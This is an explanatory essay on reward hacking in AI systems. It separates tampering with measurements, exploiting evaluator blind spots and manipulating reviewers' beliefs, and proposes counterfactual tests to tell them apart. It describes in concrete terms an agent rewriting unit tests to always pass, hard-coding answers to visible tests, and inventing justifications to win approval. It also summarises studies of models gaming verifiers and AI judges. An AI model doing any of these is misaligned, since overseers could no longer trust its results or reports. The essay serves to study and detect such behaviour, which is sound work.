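# Tampering with sensors, exploiting evaluators' blind spots and manipulating evaluators' beliefs

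## How an outcome becomes a score, and three places where this can go wrong

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without achieving what the score's designers wanted it to track. The term developed in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and it now also covers the training and testing of language models. A system can get an undeserved score in at least three ways. It can corrupt the measurement of its work, produce work whose faults the evaluator cannot see, or persuade the evaluator of something false. Each way needs a different remedy, because locking a test program against changes does not stop a system from lying persuasively, and scepticism does not help a reviewer who is shown a fake reading.

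### From outcome to score

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a payments function. The function should charge a fee of 2.5 per cent, rounded to the nearest cent, but it always rounds down. On a payment of $10.30 the fee comes to 25.75 cents, so the function should charge 26 cents but charges 25.

The agent edits the code. The *outcome* is what the edit actually brings about, whether or not anyone can observe it. Here, it is whether the function now charges the right fee on every payment. Nobody can check every payment, so the company relies on a *measurement*, a reading that should depend on the outcome. In this case, a test program runs the function on twenty amounts and prints how many of the fees match a list of correct ones. An *evaluator* (a person, a model or another program) forms a judgment from this reading and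 whatever the agent has written about its work, and the judgment produces a *score*. Training then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, or the company selects the version that scored best. The outcome affects training only through the measurement, the judgment and the score.

In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward signal, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose expected sum it learns to maximise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the system that produces this number a reward process. It typically contains an implemented reward function, usually a computer program, and a mechanism that collects sensory data for that function. Sometimes it also has a channel through which the user can update the function. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes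 rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at time *t* is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task that the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the process actually produces and the agent optimises.

Nobody can write down a formula like the one for rocks and diamonds for most of what people want from a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a learned imitation of human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they let the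 language model produce answers and adjust it towards the ones that the reward model rates highly. The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the reward model's rating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step as maximising the expected rating minus β times a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts away from a reference model. The penalty is included because the rating is "at best a proxy objective" (Lambert, 2025), and a model that optimises it too hard goes wrong.

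RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to finish training a language model. Some replace the human raters with an AI judge. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a checker or a set of unit tests supplies the score directly. An agent like the one in the payments example could well be scored by a mix of these methods, with a test program scoring the code and a person or a model reading the accompanying report.

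### Why optimisation finds the errors in a score

Wang and colleagues define a proxy gap, Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the value of an output by the developers' real objective and r̃ is the value that the score assigns to it. The gap does more harm when a system is trained on the score, because training favours high-scoring outputs whether they are good or merely overrated. Suppose a system makes a hundred attempts to repair the payments function. Ten fix the fault, and five pass all twenty tests but leave the fault in place for amounts the tests don't cover. The test program gives all fifteen the same mark, so training makes all fifteen more likely. If the five bad repairs are also easier to write, they can crowd out the ten good ones. This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the tests or intend to cheat.

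When the evaluator is itself a learned model, strong optimisation also pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its ratings are least reliable, as Wang and colleagues explain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a reward model on Atari games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. If people had kept giving feedback during training, they could have corrected the loopholes as the agent found them.

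Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, trace the general idea to economic policy, where Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, formalise it. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance according to the true reward function, and they call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Because the definition depends on true reward, a surprising route to a high score is not by itself a hack. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, as the kind of creative solution that designers want and have to tell apart from loopholes.

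### Three ways to an undeserved score

*Sensor tampering* means changing the measuring process so that the reading no longer depends on the outcome as intended. In the payments case, the agent opens the test program and replaces the comparison with a line that always reports a match. The program now prints twenty out of twenty, and would print the same for a function that charged no fee. A less drastic edit, which accepts any fee within one cent of the correct one, also counts, because the reading still responds to large errors but no longer to the error the company cares about. In either case, the evaluator may reason correctly from a misleading reading and still reach the wrong conclusion.

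*Blind-spot exploitation* means producing work with faults that an intact measurement or an unpressured evaluator does not detect. Here the agent leaves the test program alone. Its new code adds half a cent to the fee and then cuts off the fraction, which correctly gives 26 cents on the $10.30 payment. But the function handles refunds as negative amounts, and the same steps turn −25.75 cents into −25.25 and then into −25, when the right answer is −26. All twenty test amounts are positive, so the program prints twenty out of twenty, and this time the score is accurate for the amounts tested. The gap in the tests existed before the agent wrote its code. The blind spot may also be in the evaluator, as when a reviewer sees the faulty line but lacks the time or expertise to notice what it does to a refund.

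*Belief manipulation* means giving the evaluator arguments or cues that lead them to misjudge something they would otherwise have judged correctly. It breaks the link between measurement and judgment. Suppose the agent's repair still charges a 25-cent fee on $10.30, and the test program, which the agent hasn't altered, shows 19 of 20 tests passing. In its report, the agent falsely claims that the card network requires merchants to round fees down to the cent, that the test's expected value is out of date, and that the 25-cent fee is therefore correct. The reviewer would have sent the work back because of the failed test, but believes the explanation and approves the work.

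In all three versions the reviewer ends up falsely believing that the function charges the right fee, so what defines belief manipulation is how the reviewer came to that belief. Without the agent's explanation, the reviewer who sees the nineteen-out-of-twenty result rejects the repair, whereas with the doctored test program or the untested refunds, the reviewer approves it even if the agent says nothing. A formal model can make this comparison exact. The same distinction matters in the diamond-vault thought experiments, in which people rely on cameras to tell whether a diamond is still in its vault, because they could come to believe wrongly that it is safe in more than one way.

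An agent can also combine the routes. For example, it might edit the test program, which is sensor tampering, and then falsely tell the reviewer that the edit corrects a mistake in the expected values, which is belief manipulation. The reviewer's approval may depend on both.

### How published vocabularies divide the field

Other researchers classify these failures differently, and "tampering" in particular covers quite different behaviour from one paper to the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divides reward hacking in two. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, which gives high reward to behaviour nobody wanted. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, which includes the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the reward model works from, the code that implements it, and the machine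 register that holds the result. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate reward model would in principle prevent gaming, while tampering may call for more robust software, hardware and feedback channels.

Sensor tampering and blind-spot exploitation fall fairly clearly on opposite sides of this line, but persuasion can fall on either. A false explanation that fools a finished reward model looks like an adversarial input (an input crafted to make a model err), which the 2018 paper counts as gaming. If a human rater believes the same explanation and the rater's verdict is used to train the next reward model, the explanation has corrupted the feedback, which is tampering. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set gaming aside and distinguish tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives. They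 treat people as part of the reward process, and mention as a possible present-day case the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) go furthest in this direction in *REALab*, a platform for simulating tampering problems. In their formal model, the feedback provider gives true feedback D, and the agent receives c(S, K, D), where c is a corruption function, S the state of the world and K the agent's query. When the feedback comes from a person, S includes the person's mental state and sources of information. The model therefore treats both misleading the supervisor and disturbing the equipment as tampering, and most of the paper's examples concern the manipulation of humans. The paper distinguishes tampering from gaming with the example of an AI economist that must improve a list of indicators.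 The AI is gaming if it sacrifices something important that the list leaves out, and tampering if it influences the surveys so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to maintain the feedback mechanism, though they can measure how much corruption occurs.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for writers of safety standards, uses narrower terms. It reserves *measurement tampering* for interference with sensors or data collection and *reward tampering* for changes to the reward function or its calculation. It lists deception and persuasion as separate risks. The catalogue associates measurement tampering mainly with systems that act in the physical world, and reward tampering with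 software such as coding assistants. The payments case is hard to classify this way, because its test program both takes the measurement and forms part of the code that computes the reward. The catalogue also describes measurement tampering as a subset of specification gaming, another common name for reward hacking, whereas Everitt's paper contrasts tampering with gaming.

Wang and colleagues sort cases into four levels by the part of the system that the model exploits. The feature level covers surface traits that raise scores, such as length and flattery. The representation level covers shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning. The evaluator level covers both blind-spot exploitation and manipulation of the judge, and the environment level covers test rewriting, reward tampering and camera-angle hacks. The two problems at the evaluator level need different defences. A reviewer who ignored the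 agent's explanation would not be fooled by the false story about card networks but would still miss the refunds. Camera-angle hacks are also of two kinds. A robot that turns the camera has tampered with a sensor, while one that moves its hand so that an untouched camera shows a misleading view has exploited a blind spot.

Work on coding agents and language model outputs has added yet more schemes:

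- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to the division between tampering and blind spots. Among its six categories it separates changes to evaluation code from special-casing, where the agent tailors its work to the visible checks and fails the general task.
- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, spread changes to the checks over three classes. Modifying a test is evaluation gaming, overwriting the grading function is reward tampering, and patching the program that runs the tests is environment exploitation.
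- *HARVE* (2026) deals with text answers that fool a reward model, for instance by citing invented court cases or siding with the user, and has no class for tampering at all.
- *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the two jointly specify a task.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses only two classes: *grader gaming*, in which a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring, and *solution contamination*, in which it obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In their logs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, some agents commented out assertion checks to pass unit tests. The paper classifies this as grader gaming, although commenting out the checks may well alter the measurement.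 The main schemes give the payments example the following labels.

| Vocabulary | Agent alters the test program | Code fails only on untested refunds | Agent explains the discrepancy away |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Reward tampering | Reward gaming | Gaming or tampering, depending on whether it fools the reward model or corrupts its training feedback |
| Kumar and colleagues | Tampering | Reward gaming | Tampering |
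| Gipiškis and colleagues | Measurement or reward tampering | Specification gaming | Deception or persuasion |
| Wang and colleagues | Environment level | Evaluator level | Evaluator level |
| Hamin and Edelman | Grader gaming | Grader gaming | No class of its own |

Solution contamination is not one of the three routes. Suppose the payments agent finds and installs a later release of the same software, in which the maintainers have already corrected the rounding. Customers now pay the right fee, the tests measure this correctly, and the reviewer who approves the work has no false beliefs about the function. The mistake would be to conclude from the score that the agent can repair such faults by itself.

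## Tests that tell the three apart

One way to find out which route led to an undeserved score is to change one part of the evaluation, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the score falls. A small model shows which parts to change.

### A small model

Let *y* be the true quality of the work. In the payments example, *y* records which payments the function charges correctly, and the work is good only if that is all of them. The agent takes an action *a*, the evaluator receives a reading *o*, and a message *m*, such as the agent's report, may come with the work. A function *M* describes the measuring process:

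o = M(y, a)

From the reading and the message, the evaluator forms a belief *b*, the probability that the work is good:

b(o, m) = P(y good | o, m)

The evaluator approves the work if *b* is high enough.

The action produces the work, and so determines *y*, but it can also affect the instrument directly, which is why *a* appears inside *M*. If the agent leaves the instrument alone, the reading is M₀(y), which depends only on the work. The evaluator normally reasons as if every reading came from M₀.

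Sensor tampering changes *M* so that M(y, a) no longer equals M₀(y). After the agent replaces the comparison in the test program, the reading is twenty out of twenty whatever the function does. A blind spot is a class of bad work for which M₀ gives the same reading as for good work. A function that fails only on refunds is in such a class, because all twenty test amounts are positive. Belief manipulation occurs when *y* is bad and b(o, m) is greater than b(o, no message). The false story about the card network has this effect on a reviewer who has seen the failed test.

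The condition for manipulation compares only beliefs, so even a true report can meet it. Suppose the agent truthfully reports that its repair passed two hundred further tests, but the function still fails on refunds. The report meets the condition because it has made the reviewer more confident in bad work. Definitions of deception that require intent would exclude this case.

### The same model as a diagram

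Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which square nodes stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it tries to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one quantity can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In a diagram of the payments example, three paths lead from the agent's action to its score:

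- action → work → reading → belief → score
- action → instrument → reading → belief → score
- action → message → belief → score

Tampering works through the instrument and manipulation through the message. Blind-spot exploitation follows the same causal paths as honest work.

In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. It can have such a goal for a node in the diagram only if the node lies on a path from its decision to its reward. A path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another. A designer who removed the paths through the instrument and the message would rule out tampering and manipulation but learn nothing about blind spots, because the arrows don't show how closely the reading follows the work.

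The paper splits the tampering path in two. In simplified notation, the agent's reward is R(o; θ) and its observation is o = O(s; φ), where *s* is the state of the world and θ and φ are settings the agent may be able to change. Changing θ is *reward function tampering*, and changing φ is *input tampering*. The paper illustrates each with a version of its grid of rocks and diamonds. In the first, the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The user wants only diamonds, but an agent that maximises its reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything. In the second, stepping on a tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

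The setting φ corresponds to *M* in the small model, while θ belongs to the evaluator. An agent judged by a program could therefore corrupt the score while leaving every reading accurate, by changing the code that turns readings into scores. The test program in the payments case both produces the readings and scores them, so it makes sense to treat scoring code as part of the instrument.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that input tampering deprives an agent of information it needs for its work if the agent relies on the same observations as its reward function. The payments agent is in this position if it uses the test results to find out whether its edits work. When the evaluator has a separate instrument, the agent can corrupt that instrument without losing information it needs, so the incentive to tamper is stronger.

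The diagrams also show exactly what the evaluator cannot see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses them to prove a theorem about the limits of training systems to be honest. It calls a variable observable if an arrow runs directly from it into the decision in question, and latent otherwise. For the reviewer of the payments function, the reading and the message are observable and the quality of the work is latent. Feedback cannot depend directly on a latent variable, so anything that corrupts the reading or the message also corrupts the feedback.

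### Three counterfactual tests

Each test below changes one part of the evaluation and leaves the work unchanged. The tests follow from the model and are not an established protocol, though published experiments have used close variants of two of them.

- *Clean instrument.* Rerun the measurement with a copy of the instrument that the agent has never touched, and let the evaluator judge the new reading.
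- *Extra reading.* Give the evaluator a further measurement of the same work, or more time to examine it.
- *Fresh judge.* Remove the persuasive content and have an evaluator who never saw it judge the same reading.

A fall in the score is informative only if the work is bad. An agent may correct a real mistake in the test program, and the old copy would then mark down good work. An honest report may explain a harmless warning, and a reviewer who never sees the explanation may reject a sound repair. Somebody therefore has to establish the work's true quality first, at least for a sample.

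The clean copy must date from before the agent acted, because a second reading from the same instrument may repeat the error. Kumar and colleagues show how this can happen in their simulated world, which stores a reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block. To write each new value, the system moves the offset block to a position it calculates from the base block's original position. The next update therefore repairs the damage if the agent has pushed the offset block, but if the agent has pushed the base block, every later reading is wrong.

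A fall in this test also doesn't show that the agent caused the fault. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system whose anemometer jams and then always shows no wind. A working anemometer would expose the false readings, just as it would if the system had jammed the first one. To call the fault tampering, an investigator also needs evidence that the system's action changed the instrument.

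The extra-reading test is the least specific of the three, since a good independent check exposes bad work however it got past the evaluator. Even if the agent had doctored the test program, a manual check of the $10.30 payment would reveal that the function still rounds down. A lower score after the extra reading suggests a blind spot when the other two tests do not lower the score.

An agent that special-cases the visible tests gives this result. For example, it might store the right fees for the twenty test amounts in a table and leave the fault in place for every other payment. The original test program still prints twenty out of twenty, and the agent doesn't need to persuade the reviewer, but testing a twenty-first amount reveals the fault.

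Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave language models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker only tested whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name would pass. The researchers then ran the same answer through a second checker that gave every train and car a new name but kept their properties the same. A list of names fails this second check because it relies on the old names, which a real rule doesn't use.

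Models trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family, produced answers that passed the first check and failed the second. The other models tested produced none. Of the 498 such answers, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks, and GPT-5-mini went from none at its low reasoning setting to 84 at its high one. The models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened between the two scores and kept widening, while with the renaming checker it stayed near zero. These results all come from one family of logic puzzles, so they don't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

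The experiment most similar to the fresh-judge test is in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), but it runs the comparison in the opposite direction, by adding persuasive content to finished work. The researchers took 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, each containing screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. They rewrote only the reasoning and asked nine AI judges whether the task had succeeded. In one record, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March, and a judge originally called the task a failure. After the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed it, the same judge called the task a success.

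Rewrites that invented progress made GPT-4o and another judge, GLM-4.1V, pass failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Rewrites that only made the reasoning sound more competent typically added 5 to 10 points.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why the actions have to stay fixed. The researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and another to play them down, and the judges overrated the second by about 20 points. But an instruction about tone can also change what an agent does, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the words.

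Telling a judge to ignore the message is a weak substitute for removing it. When the researchers warned GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning, invented progress still raised its false approvals by 18 points, compared with 27 without the warning. A person who has heard a persuasive story may be no better at setting it aside, so the test requires an evaluator who has never heard it.

### A numerical example

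Suppose that half of all repairs are good. Good repairs always pass the tests, and flawed ones pass 20 per cent of the time. Out of a hundred repairs, fifty good ones and ten flawed ones pass, so a reviewer who sees a pass should believe that the repair is good with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

Now suppose the agent alters the test program so that every flawed repair passes. All hundred repairs pass but only fifty are good, so the probability that a passing repair is good is 0.5. The reviewer doesn't know the program has changed and still believes it is 0.83.

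A blind spot can produce the same numbers if training shifts the agent's mistakes towards faults that the tests miss, because every flawed repair may then pass an untouched test program. Wang and Huang (2026) model how such a shift arises in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A covered aspect carries weight λr + (1 − λ)w in the agent's choices, where *w* is its importance to the developer, *r* is its weight in the score, and λ measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour. An uncovered aspect carries only (1 − λ)w. Under the model's assumptions, the agent puts less effort into uncovered aspects than would serve the developer best.

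Manipulation changes the reviewer's assumptions instead. Suppose the agent falsely claims that the tests catch nearly everything, and the reviewer comes to believe that flawed work passes only 5 per cent of the time. After a pass, the reviewer's confidence that the work is sound rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95, though the true probability is still 0.83.

| Situation | Passes per hundred repairs | Reviewer's belief after a pass | True share of good work among passes |
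|---|---|---|---|
| No exploitation | 60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Agent alters the test program | 100 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Faults shift to what the tests miss | 100 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| False claim about the tests | 60 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Scores alone cannot distinguish tampering from exploiting the blind spot. A company's pass rate would rise from 60 to 100 percent in both cases, as it would if the agent had learned to do everything correctly.

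Rerunning the hundred repairs on a clean copy of the test program distinguishes tampering from the blind spot. After tampering, forty of the flawed repairs now fail, which brings the number of passes back down to sixty. With the blind spot, all hundred pass again, but an extra check would reveal the problem if it covered what the tests miss. The false claim does not change the pass rate, but the reviewer's figure returns to 0.83 with a new reviewer who never heard the claim.

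Whether the false claim does any harm depends on how sure the reviewer needs to be. A reviewer who needs a confidence of at least 0.9 would hold back all sixty passing repairs without the claim, but approves them all with it, including the ten flawed ones. A reviewer who needs only 0.8 approves the ten flawed repairs either way. In that case the claim raises the reviewer's confidence but doesn't change the decision, and the flawed repairs get through because of ordinary gaps in the tests.

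### Hard cases

Copying a leaked answer fits none of the three routes. None of the tests should lower the score, because the work is good. The evaluator is instead wrong about the agent's ability. If *y* stands for that ability, a task with a leaked answer has a blind spot, because capable and incapable agents get the same reading. A new task without a leak would tell them apart.

Sometimes two of these tests lower the score. For example, an agent might edit the test program and pass the edit off as a correction to a reviewer who would reject an unexplained change. If the original program is restored, the agent's work fails again, and if the explanation is removed, the edit looks suspicious, so the reviewer rejects the work in either case.

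Two exploits can also hide each other. Suppose the reviewer never looks at the test file, and the agent's report says that any older copy of the tests contains out-of-date values. If an investigator substitutes a clean copy, the reviewer sees a failure but already has an explanation for it. Bringing in a fresh judge removes the explanation, but the doctored program still reports a perfect result. Only making both changes together would lower the score, so an investigator who makes one at a time could wrongly clear the agent of both exploits.

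Work that is hard to assess falls between a blind spot and manipulation. Wang and Huang distinguish an agent that exploits the gaps in a fixed evaluation from one that widens them by producing outputs that are harder to judge accurately. They conjecture, without a complete proof, that agents start to widen the gaps once they pass some threshold of capability. Suppose the payments agent buries its faulty rounding in a rewrite of four thousand lines. The reviewer would find the fault with another day, which suggests a blind spot. But the reviewer would also find it in a short version of the same code, which suggests that the length is a misleading cue.

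The fresh-judge test doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that an investigator can remove the message without altering the work, and here the bulk is part of the work. Some of the answers that Helff and colleagues collected raise the same difficulty. They looked like general rules but listed individual cars by name, so the disguise and the answer were the same text.

### What counts as the instrument

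Suppose an agent places a picture of a diamond in front of a working camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but Everitt and colleagues count this as input tampering because the picture breaks the relation between the camera's reading and the features of the world that the task is about, such as where the diamonds are. Some changes to this relation don't count, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. The agent tampers only if it pushes the relation outside its "intended range of variation".

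The result of the clean-instrument test depends on what the investigator copies. If the copy is just a second camera in the same position, it also records the picture, so the score doesn't fall and the case looks like a blind spot of cameras in general. If the instrument also includes a clear view of the scene, a clean copy has no picture in front of it and the score falls. Either definition of the instrument is valid, but the investigator has to choose one before running the test.

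The same choice arises when the agent suppresses a log entry. Suppose the payments software writes a warning whenever a fee doesn't match the agreed rate, and the agent switches the warnings off. The log is then an instrument, and running the function with the original settings brings the warnings back. Wang and colleagues likewise group suppressing error logs with rewriting tests. But if the agent keeps the log itself, as a diary of its work, leaving out an entry is more like omitting something from a report. There is no independent recorder to restore and no false sentence to remove, so only an extra reading exposes the omission.

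In some cases there is no natural line between corrupting a measurement and doing the task. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI whose task is to raise the air pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it has clearly corrupted the measurement. If it builds one dome around the whole planet and pumps in air, it has raised the pressure. If the small domes grew until they merged, the cheating would at some point become doing the task. Armstrong's definition therefore requires the agent to manipulate a "narrow measurement channel", one much smaller than the property it measures, and he accepts that some cases will be ambiguous. A commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If that is right, the definition is still imprecise, but ambiguous cases might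 seldom arise in practice.

People can be part of the instrument too. Armstrong counts threatening the humans who decide the reward as taking over a measurement channel, and Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because the user's wishes then become easier to satisfy. Such an assistant may never make a false claim, but the person giving the ratings no longer has the preferences that the ratings were meant to express. Under the narrower definition of an instrument, which covers only devices and programs, a lie to a reviewer is manipulation, and the test for it uses a fresh judge. If the instrument includes the reviewer, the lie is tampering, and the test uses a clean copy of the instrument. That copy is a reviewer who hasn't heard the lie, so the two tests are the same.

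## What the diamond-vault scenarios assume

The best-known diamond vault is the SmartVault, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The report came from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that together can stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system does. The system might make the diamond look safe without keeping it safe. This scenario makes assumptions that the payments example doesn't.

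### How the vault chooses a plan

The system chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A trained model, the *predictor*, takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
2. A person watches the forecast video and judges whether the result looks good. Another model learns to imitate these judgments, so that the system can rate far more forecasts than a person could watch.
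3. A search goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating. The vault then carries it out.

A person can follow some of these action sequences, such as one that shuts a door in front of a robber. Many others are far too complicated to follow, so the person can judge them only by the predicted video. If one plan protects the diamond and another feeds the camera a false picture of it, the predicted videos may be identical and the plans may get the same rating. The plan that fools the camera may even get a higher rating, since a real defence could leave signs of a struggle on camera. This can happen even if no part of the system has the goal of losing the diamond.

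The outcome here is where the diamond ends up, the measurement is the camera image, and the evaluator is the person together with the model that imitates their judgments. Unlike the reviewer of the payments function, this evaluator judges a forecast of the camera image before anything has happened.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense contain knowledge of the tampering. It correctly forecasts what the camera will show even after the camera has stopped showing the room, which it could hardly do without representing what happened to the camera. They therefore propose adding a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

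The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer with confidence. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can understand everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching people's answers. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that anyone would notice. Developers hope the reporter will then answer harder questions truthfully.

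To see how this could fail, the report assumes that the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show how the probability of one depends on others. The person's network might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could then work in either of two ways:

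- The *direct translator* looks through the predictor's variables, finds the point where the diamond is, and gives the matching value in the person's terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Their answers to the question about the pedestal differ only in the last of these cases:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
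|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after obvious tampering | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering that no person could detect | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

Training on reliable answers covers only cases in which the two reporters agree. Both get a perfect score, so the data doesn't determine which one training produces. Adding cases of undetectable tampering wouldn't help if the same people supplied the answers, because they would mark the direct translator wrong.

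Even a few labelling mistakes can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel one video in a thousand, the human simulator can match all thousand labels by copying the mistake, while the direct translator matches 999. An appendix on data errors suggests penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, training a critic to point out how a label might be wrong, or rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. Christiano and colleagues expect such methods to make errors rare enough. They consider it a more fundamental obstacle that both reporters match the labels equally well even when every label is right.

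One way to distinguish a truthful reporter from one that copies the viewer is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. Suppose a person secretly operates the vault and hacks the camera through one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of. A viewer who considers three other flaws sees nothing wrong, but the operator can supply the right answer. These labels expose a reporter that copies the viewer, but not one that checks all hundred flaws, as an ideally thorough person would. That reporter fails only when the tampering relies on something no human knows, such as an undiscovered physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. A human simulator can thus be much better than any actual viewer and still miss the tampering that matters most.

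Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for its complexity. It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the two networks. But that dictionary grows with the predictor's network, and for a large enough predictor it could be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that penalises abrupt jumps in answers between similar cases. In the example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it rises between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and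 then reports that all is well, although the tenth robbery is almost the same as the ninth. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the model's internal state but describes a very different world. The direct translator's answers would then jump as well.

According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the human simulator's fault as a reporter is that it reasons for itself from the evidence instead of reading the answer off the predictor. The paper rejects the view that the simulator is a liar that wants the owner's approval. When it answers "yes", it tells the owner what the owner would have believed anyway. If an investigator removed that answer and asked a fresh judge to watch the video, the judge would still approve the plan, so the approval didn't depend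 on persuasion. The answer can still do some harm, because an owner who takes it for independent confirmation will become more confident than the video alone would justify. That increase in confidence is enough to meet the formal condition for belief manipulation.

### Tampered cameras and fake diamonds

In the report's two main examples of a bad plan, the vault either tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake. Christiano and colleagues have little reason to distinguish between them, because in both the predictor represents a fact that the owner can't see, and an honest reporter would say that the diamond is gone.

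The clean-instrument test easily distinguishes tampering with the camera from replacing the diamond with a fake. If the vault has tampered with the camera, an untouched camera in the same position will show an empty pedestal. If the vault has put a fake on the pedestal, the new camera will show the same picture as the old one, because both are working properly. Weighing the stone or having a jeweller examine it with a magnifying glass might expose the fake. Replacing the diamond therefore exploits a blind spot of a working camera. The difference matters to anyone without an honest reporter, because a tamper-proof camera would prevent the tampering but not the replacement.

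The same mixture appears in the appendix on narrow elicitation, where the diamond gives way to what the authors ultimately care about, people who look safe and happy on camera. They list ways in which that appearance could come about without the usual cause. Under the tests, these fall into different classes:

| What lies behind the picture of a happy person | Would a clean camera expose it? | Route |
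|---|---|---|
| The data do not come from the camera | Yes | Sensor tampering |
| The camera's light detectors have failed | Yes | Sensor tampering, if the plan caused the failure |
| The camera faces a moving picture | Only if it also gets a clear view | Depends on what counts as the instrument |
| Machines built to look human are in front of it | No | Blind spot |
| The people are actors trained to look happy | No | Blind spot |
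| Tiny computers control some of their neurons | No | Blind spot |

Nobody in this list persuades the evaluator of anything. Even the actors and the people with altered brains are part of the scene the evaluator judges.

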